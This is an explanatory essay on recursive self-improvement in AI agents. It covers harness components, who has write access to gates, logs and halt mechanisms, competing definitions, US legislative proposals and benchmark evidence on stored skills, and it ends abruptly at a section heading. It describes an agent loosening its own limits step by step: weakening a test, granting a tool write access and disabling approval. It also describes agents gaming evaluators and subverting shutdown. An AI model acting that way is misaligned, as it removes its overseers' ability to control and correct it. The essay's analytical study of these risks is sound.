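# Recursive self-improvement and self-modification: can an AI system grow more capable without altering its own governance code?

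## Which parts of an AI agent can change, and which parts govern it?

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that makes further improvement easier, as when an AI system gets better at building AI systems. Many writers equate it with self-modification, a lasting change that a system makes to its own program code or to the learned numbers in its neural network. A system can also improve in milder ways, such as keeping notes, acquiring tools or helping to train a later system. Meanwhile, the software that checks it, limits it and can shut it down may stay exactly as people wrote it. Judging how capable a system can become under those conditions requires some knowledge of its parts.

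Most of the systems in question today are agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system, built on a language model, that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and looks at the result until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers a single prompt is not an agent. The model weights are the learned numbers that determine how the neural network responds. The harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness to exclude the weights, the training data and whatever the agent is working on.

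### A coding agent and its parts

A coding agent might look after the repository of a small calendar program, which holds the program's source code, its tests and the history of changes to both. When a user reports that the program gives the wrong weekday for dates before 1900, the agent reads the report, searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests and proposes the edit to the program's owners.

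The model produces only text. The harness gives it instructions, along with tools that turn some of its text into actions such as opening a file or running a command. The harness also keeps the agent's memory, such as a note that the tests fail unless the computer's clock is set to Greenwich time. After hitting this problem a few times, the agent may save a skill, a procedure in text or code that it loads for later tasks. The skill might be a short script that sets the clock, runs the tests and lists the failures. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lasting changes like these from the agent's working state, such as a half-finished plan, which disappears when the task ends.

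These additions can matter a good deal even when the model doesn't change. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model completely solved 43 of 169 software tasks, and then 72 after engineers made a single package of changes to its harness.

Other parts control what the agent may do and how it may change. An evaluator scores each proposed change. For the calendar program, the evaluator is the test suite and the person who reads the proposed edit. A gate then admits or rejects the change. On the code-hosting service GitHub, the gate is the step that merges an edit into the main version of the program. GitHub lets its own Copilot agent send edits to only one branch, a line of work separate from the main version. The agent cannot approve or merge its own edits, so a human has to do both.

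Permissions determine which actions the agent can take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. Logs record what it did. A halt mechanism stops it, and a rollback restores an earlier version. Together with the evaluator and the gate, these make up the governing layer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes a similar "verification and governance layer" that includes tests, permission gates, spending limits and audit records.

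The last part is the updater, which proposes changes to the system. In the example, it is a routine that reviews finished tasks and drafts new notes and skills. At a company that trains models, it could be an entire training process.

### Who has write access

Most of the governing layer is itself harness software, so saying that an agent is "improving its harness" is ambiguous. Ren and colleagues' formal definition puts safety constraints in the same bundle as prompts, memory and tools. An agent that rewrites something in the bundle may have built a better search tool, or it may have loosened its own limits. Gertler and colleagues object to calling both "self-improvement", and they illustrate the problem with a sequence of edits, none of which need look like a loss of control on its own. An agent changes a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool the power to write files, then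 switches off the approval step that governed the tool.

It is more useful to ask who has write access to each part, meaning who can alter it, directly or through another part. The table shows a typical arrangement for the calendar program's agent. It combines GitHub's merge rules with the rules of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

| Part | People or programs with write access | The agent's own access |
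|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, through training | None by design |
| Harness program, including the updater | The developer, through new releases | None by design |
| Instruction files | The repository's owners | Edits on request |
| Memory | The agent; people can edit or delete notes | Full |
| Skills and tool settings | Users and the repository's owners | With approval from the user or a reviewing model |
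| Source code and tests | The repository's owners | Full on its own branch, none on the main version |
| Gate | The repository's administrators | None by design |
| Permissions | Users, within limits that their organization sets | With approval, and never beyond the organization's limits |
| Logs | The harness program, automatically | Depends on where the logs sit |
| Halt mechanism | The user and the developer | None by design |

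The tests are files in the repository, so the agent can edit part of its own evaluator. The safeguard is that a person sees the altered test before it reaches the main version. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness whose properties a proof checker can verify, and it warns more generally that an agent can raise its score by making the standard easier to meet if it can change the evaluator or weaken the statement of the theorem it has to prove.

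Commercial coding agents already restrict writes to certain files. Anthropic's Claude Code applies special rules to any attempt to write to protected paths, which are files and folders that hold the repository's state and the agent's own configuration. The agent's memory notes are exempt. OpenAI's Codex protects the folder with the repository's history, even inside a workspace that the agent can otherwise write to. Anthropic also provides managed settings, which a company deploys to its employees' machines and which the employees do not edit.

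An agent can also gain write access indirectly, which is harder to see. GitHub can run automated workflows on a proposed edit. By default, a person must first approve these workflows if the edit comes from the Copilot agent. Administrators can waive this approval, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from the agent could then gain write access to the repository. The agent's formal permissions would not change. Anthropic's list of protected paths addresses a similar case. It includes any folder from which Claude Code reloads and runs extension code when a file changes, because writing to such a folder in effect modifies the harness.

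Gertler and colleagues want to keep the log of changes in a store that the agent cannot write to and that accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. They concede that safe storage does not prove that the log is complete or that a recorded action matches the one the agent carried out.

### One round of improvement

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, offer a notation that shows where each part enters. They write the state of a system in round *t* as

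$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

Here *B* stands for the computing substrate, the hardware and basic software on which everything runs. *A* covers the saved artifacts, such as memory, skills, tools and workflows, and *θ* is the model weights. One round of improvement then takes three steps:

$$\mathcal{D}_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t)$$

$$\Delta_t^{\star} \sim \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(\mathcal{D}_t)$$

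$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

In the first line, the updater *U* takes the current state and some experience *X* and produces a set of candidate changes, *D*. *Q* is a probability distribution because the same updater may propose different changes on different runs. In the second line, the evaluator *J* guides the choice of one change, *Δ\**. The third line commits that change, producing the starting state for the next round. The gate has no symbol, but it sits between the second and third lines, where the selected change either becomes part of the system or does not.

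Suppose the calendar agent has fixed fifty bugs and waited nine minutes for the tests each time. This history is *X*. The updater drafts three skills: one runs the tests in parallel, one runs only the tests relevant to the edited file, and one skips the slow tests. An evaluator that measures only the time per bug will favor the third, and unless the gate applies another check, every later round will start from an agent that skips tests. Gong and colleagues state that their equations do not assume that an accepted change makes the system either more capable or safer.

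They also show how to measure the effect of selection by comparing the evaluator's choices with random ones. Suppose one proposal leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30%. Choosing between them at random gives an average rate of 20%. If the evaluator always picks the second, the rate is 30%, and the extra ten percentage points come from selection, since the proposals are the same in both cases.

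The subscripts on *U* and *J* allow the updater and the evaluator to differ from one round to the next, although neither is part of the state *S* that the round updates. A new skill changes *A* but not *U* or *J*. A bad skill harms the tasks that use it, whereas Gong and colleagues point out that a change to the rule for admitting skills can affect many later updates. Locking the evaluator would mean dropping the subscript on *J*, so that the same evaluator is used in every round. The system could still get better at improving, because the candidates in the first line depend on *S* as well as on *U*, so an agent with better tools and notes may draft better proposals under an unchanged procedure.

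The separation is less clean when a neural network does the judging. In auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. If the usual reviewing model is unavailable, the program usually falls back on the model running the session. The same weights *θ* then produce the actions and review them, so retraining those weights would change both the agent and its reviewer.

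### Three meanings of "governance"

An AI system's "governance", or "governance code", can mean any of three things. One is the machinery that admits changes to the system, made up of the evaluator and the gate. For the calendar agent, these are the tests and the person who merges changes.

Another is the set of limits on what the agent can do while it works. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, calls permissions "externalized governance" because the harness enforces rules that designers would otherwise have to write into the prompt and hope the model follows. Anthropic's documentation likewise distinguishes instructions, which influence what the model tries to do, from the Claude Code program, which controls what is allowed. Beneath the permissions there is usually a sandbox, a boundary around the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach. Permissions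 and sandboxes can fail separately. For example, Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that stays inside its sandbox but destroys something there without authorization. Approval rules, in turn, cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

The remaining sense of "governance" is the goals and values that training has left in the model weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to report a failed test honestly. Much of an agent's conduct depends on these because permissions are coarse. Permission to edit a file, for example, allows both good and bad edits.

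Engineers can run the admission machinery and the action limits as separate programs, under another account or on another machine, and deny the agent write access to them. They cannot separate learned values this way. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks the changeable layers of an agent by how well people can inspect and reverse them. A text file that describes the agent's role ranks highest, because anyone can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. Memory ranks lower, because a reviewer can see what the agent stored but not how strongly it will affect later decisions. Weights rank last. A change to them, in Tallam's phrase, "alters the interpreter of the instruction". Engineers can restore a saved copy, but they learn what a change has done mainly by watching how the model behaves. Tallam's scores are rough judgments, not measurements, though the order is plausible.

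Researchers can find some of the parts of a network that govern its behavior. Gong and colleagues cite work that identified features, or patterns of internal activity, involved in refusing harmful requests. Disabling selected features could make a model comply, but the features interacted and partly duplicated one another, so they do not form a module that an engineer could remove or mark as read-only. Ordinary training also disturbs them, and Gong and colleagues cite studies in which further training on apparently harmless material weakened a model's safety behavior.

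Developers can freeze all the weights, as they do in the arrangement above. This fixes the learned values along with everything else in the network, so the agent can learn only in its notes, skills and tools. Its behavior can still change, because Ren and colleagues describe it as the joint product of the weights and the harness, and the same model may act differently once its memory has filled up. A developer who wants the model itself to become more capable has to retrain the same weights that encode its values.

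So a proposal to lock an AI system's governance while the system improves needs to specify whether it would lock the mechanism that approves changes, the limits on actions, or the values in the weights. Which of these can a safeguard lock?

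## What does recursive self-improvement mean?

Whether a safeguard can lock the approval mechanism while a system keeps improving recursively depends partly on what "recursive" means. Some writers would call a system recursive even if it improves under a fixed evaluator, while others use the term only if the evaluator changes too. The disagreement predates the systems it now applies to. It has also reached the US Congress, where a representative has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement and pointed to a bill that does not define the term.

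### Machines that design machines

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not require the first machine to change, because it could remain unaltered while the machines it designed, and those they designed in turn, surpassed it.

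Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, presents Good's passage alongside others from the early years of computing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected rapid progress from a machine that "improves both itself and its model of itself". The mathematician John von Neumann wrote about automata that build other automata, and proposed a critical level of complexity above which an automaton could build something more complex than itself. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers write something like a child's mind, with little mechanism in it, and then educate it. People have since used "self-improvement" for machines that rewrite themselves, machines that build other machines and machines that learn from lessons, though these are quite different things.

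Good's argument also leaves a gap, because each machine could design a better one while the total improvement stays small. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, every later machine will be less than 22% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers closed the gap by explicitly assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation, an assumption Yampolskiy reports as the proportionality thesis.

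In a series of essays in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of an improving system stays fixed. Natural selection produced human brains, and brains produced tools and science, but none of those inventions redesigned the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own ways of thinking would have no such "protected" level, and Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up sharply as a result. Yampolskiy gives Yudkowsky's term for the ordinary case, in which one component optimizes another, as "non-recursive optimization".

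The definition rules out a fixed updater, but it is less clear that it rules out a fixed gate. Yudkowsky's comparison concerns the machinery that finds improvements, and a system could revise all of that machinery while a gate on another computer still controlled which revisions took effect. Read literally, a definition with no protected level would also rule out the gate, because every governing layer would be within the system's reach and none could be locked.

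In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* returned to a definition closer to Good's, in which recursive self-improvement means an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Such a system could be less broadly capable than Good's machine, since it only has to be good at building AI, but it would have to be more independent than most agents because people could do none of the work. Anthropic wrote that its models were "not there yet". They could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but were much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

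Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI does most of the work of AI development, people still choose the directions and judge the results, and the gains compound. Because Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, this future would fall short of full recursive self-improvement. It would qualify under a broader definition that requires only that the gains from each round increase the capacity to make the next.

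### Yampolskiy's three grades

Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software by how deep the changes go. The lowest level is self-modification, which in his scheme produces no improvement. Examples include a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection and a commercial program that scrambles its code so that competitors can't figure out how it works. Both keep the same underlying algorithm.

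Yampolskiy uses "self-modification" more narrowly than a discussion of safeguards requires. For that discussion, the term needs to cover any lasting change to a system's own weights or code, for better or worse. An edit that speeds up an agent and switches off an approval step would be self-modification in this wider sense, but not in Yampolskiy's.

The middle grade, self-improvement, covers software that tunes itself to its task or its users. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many candidate solutions, scores them with a known measure of fitness and derives new candidates from the best. The results improve quickly at first, then more slowly as the easy gains run out. The search algorithm itself is unlikely to become fundamentally better.

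Recursive self-improvement is the top grade, in which the system "gets better at getting better". Each version must be better than the original at optimizing later versions. The system must also be able to replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach, more than once. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not, because it makes the system faster without making it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015 and called the idea purely theoretical.

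Yampolskiy adds a stronger condition, that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. This is hard to use as a test. Even ten rounds of improvement could not confirm it, and a system would fail if its tenth round helped less than its ninth, even if every round had made the next one easier. The condition also does not fit well with his own suggestion that recursive systems might differ in how many fundamental improvements they can make, possibly with an upper limit. A regulator who waited for proof of increasing returns would not act until the process was well under way.

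Whether a new version of a system is an improvement depends on the measure. An engineer can measure the speed or errors of a program with one job, but a general-purpose system may get better in one domain and worse in another. Yampolskiy suggests something like an IQ test for machines.

Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct from indirect recursive self-improvement by who makes the changes. In the direct form, the system is responsible for all of them. The indirect form includes teams of people and AI programs, and groups of AI systems that work together. He doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word for the mixed teams, because computer scientists were already using better and better software to write better AI but had not been enhanced themselves. Anthropic's account of its work in 2026, in which agents write and test code toward goals that people set, fits the indirect form.

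A system could also look for improvements in two ways. It could search through all possible programs up to some length for one that it can prove to be better, which is guaranteed to succeed if such a program exists but would take far too much computation. Or it could work as a scientist does, engineering a replacement and testing it. Yampolskiy considered the field's fundamental open problem to be whether a system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself. Both methods include an evaluator, a proof in the first and a test in the second, and neither requires the system to be able to alter the evaluator.

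### Where the 2026 surveys draw the line

Two surveys from 2026 classify existing systems, but they differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Gong and colleagues sort changes by how long they last and what they affect. Local improvement lasts for one task, as when the calendar agent tries a fix, sees a test fail and tries another. Persistent adaptation carries over to later tasks, as when the agent saves its script for running the tests. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, as would happen if the agent rewrote the routine that drafts its skills, the score that ranks them or the rule for accepting them.

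Because of the "or" in that definition, an agent that rewrites its drafting routine counts as recursive even if its evaluator and gate are locked. An agent that rewrites its gate also counts, although the two are very different for safety purposes. An engineer therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the governing layer has changed.

Gong and colleagues treat human involvement separately, as "loop closure." The loop becomes more closed as the system takes over setting tasks, collecting feedback, proposing and selecting changes, and putting them into effect. An agent could do all of this without people yet change only its own notes. Another could propose deep changes to its updater but need a person's approval for each one. The second agent would be doing recursive development under human control, which Anthropic's definition excludes.

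Gong and colleagues also discuss A Self-Improving Coding Agent, a program that revised its own orchestration code, the part of the harness that directs the agent's work, and then did better on benchmarks. They classify this as persistent modification. Whether it is also recursive depends on how the revisions affected later updates, which a higher score does not show.

A test based on effects can also include systems whose updater seems fixed. Suppose the calendar agent saves a skill for writing skills. In Gong and colleagues' notation, the new skill belongs to *A*, the saved artifacts, and the updater *U* is unchanged. But if the updater loads that skill whenever it drafts something, the skill works as part of the drafting procedure. The agent can then change its updater indirectly by editing a folder it was always allowed to change.

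Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standards by which it judges its own progress. A calendar agent that cannot alter its tests or its gate remains bounded however capable it becomes. It may still have a lot of room to improve, since a fixed instruction to resolve as many bug reports as possible could keep an agent improving for years. Yampolskiy's review describes an older version of this idea, from Nivel and colleagues, who use "bounded autonomy" for a system in which some elements are not subject to self-modification. Their bound applies to parts of the system rather than to its standards.

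If "recursive self-improvement" meant only the open-ended kind, then by definition no system with a locked evaluator could improve recursively, however capable it became. Under the looser meaning, in which each round's gains increase the system's ability to make the next, we need evidence to determine how capable such a system could become.

### Recursion and self-modification compared

With the looser meaning of recursion and the wider meaning of self-modification, a system can have either property without the other.

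| | Changes its own weights or program code | Leaves both unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | A coding agent improves the editing tool in its own harness, then uses that tool to make further improvements to the harness | An agent keeps a checklist of why its draft skills failed, drafts better skills with it, and adds what it learns |
| Not recursive | A program that speeds up other programs works on its own code and soon finds nothing more to gain | An agent saves a note that the tests need the clock set to Greenwich time |

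The compiler-like program in the lower left is Yampolskiy's example. It optimizes source code for speed, and its input here is its own source code. He supposes that the first pass makes it 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain is zero. If these are cuts in running time, a job that took 100 seconds takes 80 after the first pass and 77.6 after the second. The program has improved by rewriting itself, but it only does the same job faster. It does not become better at spotting inefficient code, and each pass leaves less for the next to find.

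The checklist agent, in the upper right, gets better at producing skills without changing its weights or program code. Suppose its gate admits two of its first ten draft skills. The agent writes in its checklist why the other eight failed, and the gate admits four of the next ten. The agent then adds the six new failures to the checklist. Each round makes it better at producing the next set of skills. Good's machine belongs in the same cell because it designs better machines without changing itself.

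It seems better to reserve the term "self-modification" for changes to a system's own code. A saved checklist could be considered a kind of program, since the model follows it much as a computer follows code, and the case is stronger for skills that contain scripts. But if every saved instruction counted as self-modification, any agent that saves notes would be modifying itself, and the term would no longer distinguish a note about the clock from a rewritten approval step. A saved skill may still need as much scrutiny as a change to the code.

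The line between the rows is not sharp either. The note about Greenwich time saves the agent a few minutes, which it could spend drafting better skills, and nearly any gain helps a little with the next one. In Yampolskiy's comparison between buying memory and inventing a new kind, the note is like buying memory. It gives the agent more time but does not make it better at improving itself.

### What counts as the "self"?

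Yampolskiy points out that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is hard to identify. After enough rounds of rewriting, most of a system's source code will be new, so the code cannot be what makes it the same system. He proposes avoiding the problem by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

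The difficulty then is telling whether the goals are the same. If a program has its objective written into it, anyone can check whether the new version has the same one. A neural network has no such objective to read, so engineers who retrain it cannot easily tell whether they have a better version of the old system or a more capable system with somewhat different aims. If having the same goals is what makes it the same system, they may not know whether any self-improvement has taken place.

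Companies use the term more loosely. Anthropic writes that in the future its model Claude "could be continuously improved by Claude itself". Claude is the name of a series of models with different weights. When one of them helps to train the next, the series improves itself, but the individual model stays the same. The "self" could also include the company, with its staff and computers. But then a manufacturer that uses its own lathes to make better lathes would also be engaged in recursive self-improvement, and the term would have little to do with AI in particular.

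To control a system that changes over time, it may be enough to know what each version passes to the next. Gong and colleagues propose examining lineages by tracing what later systems and saved artifacts inherit from earlier ones. Suppose the owners of the calendar program replace their agent's model with a newer one and keep the skills, the notes and the merge rule. They can tell that their gate is still in place, and that any bad skill is still in the folder, without deciding whether this is the same agent.

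The opposite case is more worrying. The new model might run on another platform, where nobody has set up a merge rule. The old agent never gained write access to its gate, and the lock on the gate never failed, but the gate does not apply to the new model that now does the work.

### What US bills would ban

These distinctions could soon determine who has broken the law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian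 magazine Reason.

The summary does not mention self-improvement. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives a slightly higher threshold, a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Both definitions are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability.

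So an agent that only accumulates skills could become illegal without any change to its weights or program, if those skills brought it within the ban. The words "can easily be modified" may extend the ban further. The comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite shows that changes to the harness alone can let the same model solve many more software tasks. A model that falls outside the ban on its own, but would fall within it with a better harness or a folder of good skills, is arguably easy to modify in this sense.

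The bill itself comes closer to recursive self-improvement, though Reason reports that it uses the phrase only once and does not define it. It does define a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

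Whether this wording covers a system depends on the kind of work the system can do. The calendar agent falls outside it, however many skills it saves and however good it gets at saving them. The same agent could fall inside if it had a folder of skills for designing and running AI training experiments. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program would probably be legal even though it rewrites its own code, unless its main use was to speed up AI training. The broader phrase "could lead to" leaves some doubt about all of these cases. If a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, a prosecutor could argue that open-ended skill accumulation is itself a precursor.

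Whether the first trait covers systems already in use is also disputed. Reason argues that it does, because the sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concedes that "greatly" is open to debate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. That speedup may or may not count as "greatly". The sponsors' description weakens any claim that the bill concerns only future systems. A defendant could still argue that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which Anthropic said in June its models could not do.

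Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" on X and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which doesn't define the term. What the ban covered would therefore depend on which meaning the drafters adopted. Under Anthropic's definition, it would have covered no Anthropic model in June, when the company published that definition. Under Gong and colleagues' definition, it would cover an agent that rewrites its own updater, even if a person approved every change. Under the loosest meaning, it would cover the agent with the checklist.

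Press descriptions of a third proposal have the same problem. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it as a ban on "self-improving AI" until federal safeguards exist, while Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls it a temporary ban on "recursive AI". In Yampolskiy's scheme, these are two different grades, and "self-improving AI" includes ordinary genetic algorithms. The bill itself may be more precise than these journalists' descriptions.

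A legislator mainly worried about loss of control could leave improvement out of the definition and regulate write access instead. The law might forbid developers to deploy a system that can alter its own gate, logs or halt mechanism by any route. The calendar agent could then save any number of skills, provided none gave it write access to those parts. The Sanders–Casar bill takes a small step in this direction. According to the sponsors' summary, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, and one of the summary's two examples is "subverting shutdown commands".

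## How does an agent improve through tools, practice and stored skills?

An agent can get better at its work without write access to its gate, logs or halt mechanism, and without any change to its program code. It can revise an answer before submitting it, use and make tools, keep notes on past attempts and save skills. It can also practice, whether or not its developers use that practice to retrain the model. Gains can build up across tasks only if something remains after each task ends, such as notes, saved skills or a retrained model.

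| Route | What remains after the task |
|---|---|
| Revising an answer | The finished answer |
| Using a tool | The tool's results, such as an edited file |
| Making a tool | The tool, if the agent saves it |
| Keeping notes | The notes |
| Storing a skill | The skill |
| Updating the weights during use | Changed weights, usually until the session ends |
| Training on past attempts | Changed weights in every later session |

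### Revision and tools

In 2023 a method called Self-Refine had a model draft an answer, criticize it and rewrite it. But Chen and colleagues conclude from later research that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. Nearly all the newer systems in their survey therefore base the criticism on something external, such as the output of a program. The calendar agent gets this kind of feedback when a test fails, but not when it rereads its own code.

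Revising an output does not change the agent itself, so a calendar agent that needed six drafts to fix a bug on Monday may need six again on Tuesday.

An agent that calls a date library to find a weekday gets a more reliable answer than one that works from memory, but it is no better at dates afterward. If an agent makes a tool, however, it can keep it. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes a model that had to order all the weightlifting benches in a simulated Amazon cart and then turned its solution into reusable code. In one version, it wrote a single function for the whole task, with the original product as the default. In another, it wrote separate functions for logging in, filtering the cart and placing the order. The separate functions are more useful for later tasks, since most orders are for other products.

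### Notes and skill libraries

In Reflexion, another system from 2023, an agent that failed at a task wrote a short account of what went wrong and read it before trying again. The agent's weights stayed the same, and any improvement came from the notes. The notes helped with further attempts at the same task, but many newer agents keep notes from one task to the next.

Voyager, from the same year, played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and kept a library of the ones that worked. When it later met a similar problem, it could retrieve a saved program or combine several simple ones into a more complex one.

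Many agents now use a common format for skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. The agent first sees only a name and a short description, and loads the rest if the skill seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, though some appear in more than one source. Most of those that could be downloaded contained only the instruction file.

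A single skill can also improve over several rounds of revision and selection. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) describes a process in which the agent attempts training tasks with its current skill, and an editor then uses feedback, such as the failed runs, to write a new version. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes a check.

*SimSkill* (2026) describes a traffic simulation agent that had accumulated 150 skills and 153 pages of linked notes after about 80 hours, with no change to its model. Both contributed to its performance, the skills slightly more. The paper leaves comparing successive versions of this memory to future work, so it is unclear whether the last twenty hours helped as much as the first. The division between notes and skills is partly a convention. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes storing an agent's memory as another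 skill, in the same file format.

### How much do stored skills help?

The best-known measurements come from SkillsBench, a set of tasks that agents attempt with and without skills. An early version had 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) reports that in this version human-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while model-written skills gave no measurable gain. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports a −1.3 point effect for the model-written skills.

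The current version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Each combination attempts each task three times without skills and three times with human-written ones, always in a fresh environment. A fixed test script decides whether the agent passes. Li and colleagues found that the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

These figures are probably close to the best case. SkillsBench's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the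 right skills, and then had to pick them out from irrelevant ones.

The result for model-written skills has become worse. Li and colleagues had an agent write skills in one session and gave them to a fresh agent in another. On the three combinations they tested, the pass rate fell 8.1 to 11.5 points *below* the rate with no skills at all. Among the runs with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini that they examined closely, 10 of 12 agents never opened or mentioned the skills. In another case, writing the skill used up the time for the task. Some skills also contained confident mistakes. One instructed the agent to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimeters, and the agent's answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept that reading of the units as well.)

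The instructions told the agent not to solve the task while it was writing the skill, so it had to write advice before trying it out. A new employee who wrote a manual before doing any of the work might not do much better.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested whether skills written from records of past attempts help models with new tasks. Six models first attempted tasks in five areas, including software engineering and web search. Five models then wrote skills from the records of those attempts, both successes and failures, and each of the original six tried new tasks with skills drawn from its own attempts. Performance improved in 75% of the pairings and got worse in the rest. Average gains were modest, ranging from 0.5 points for simulated household tasks to 3.6 for spreadsheets.

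In 25 of these pairings, the same model did the tasks, wrote the skill and used it, which is the closest match to an agent improving on its own. Performance rose in 19 and fell in five. GPT-5.4 gained in all five areas, by 1.5 to 6.5 points. These gains were on unfamiliar tasks, but they came from a single round of learning.

Repeated revision produces larger measured gains. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with skills that a model wrote before attempting any task, and these made almost no difference. An agent then revised each failed skill up to five times, running the task again after each revision. For every instruction in the skill, a second model recorded whether the agent had followed it, ignored it or never needed it. Suppose a skill includes an instruction to give a total in dollars, but the agent leaves the total in euros because all the orders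 are in euros. The instruction is correct, so the reviser should make it harder to overlook. If the agent had followed the instruction and still failed, the instruction itself might be wrong.

After these revisions, the three agents solved a share of the SkillsBench tasks 22 to 25 percentage points higher than with no skill. Much of this gain came from having several chances, since a task counted as solved once any revision passed. When Tan and colleagues ran the unrevised skills five more times, the agents solved 44 to 48 of the 87 tasks at least once, compared with 54 to 59 after revision, an advantage of nine to eleven tasks. In one set of 24 tasks that an agent had solved only after revision, the final skill worked again about 86% of the time. But the agent revised each skill on the same task that it was then scored on, so these figures don't show how well the skills would work on other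 tasks.

Other studies report mixed results. Gautam and colleagues had models refine their own skills without access to any tests, which closed 47 to 67% of the gap to human-written skills. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that every method of learning skills beat having none, but that stronger models did not reliably write better ones. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) also reports that an agent's own skills helped, though less than human-written ones. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, found that model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones, and that weaker models benefited more consistently. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit across 56 tasks when researchers pasted general skills into the prompt and gave each model a single attempt.

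So the early SkillsBench finding holds for skills that a model writes before trying the work, but not for skills based on experience, which usually help a little and can help more with good feedback. These experience-based skills can also carry over between tasks and models. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested robot agents that already had a skill for their task. When the agents could also choose skills from other tasks, their first-attempt success rate rose by 5 to 12.5 points, depending on the model.

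Huang and colleagues also found a way to write better skills. They had GPT-5.4 compare effective skills with ineffective ones, and the effective ones stood out for describing specific ways of failing, giving concrete actions and listing risky actions to avoid. Adding these criteria to the instructions for writing skills improved results in all nine combinations they tried, by an average of 1.55 points. This is a small example of recursion in the looser sense, because experience with one set of skills improved the next set while the weights stayed fixed. However, researchers organized the process, and it ran only once.

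### EvoAgent: the agent proposes and the user decides

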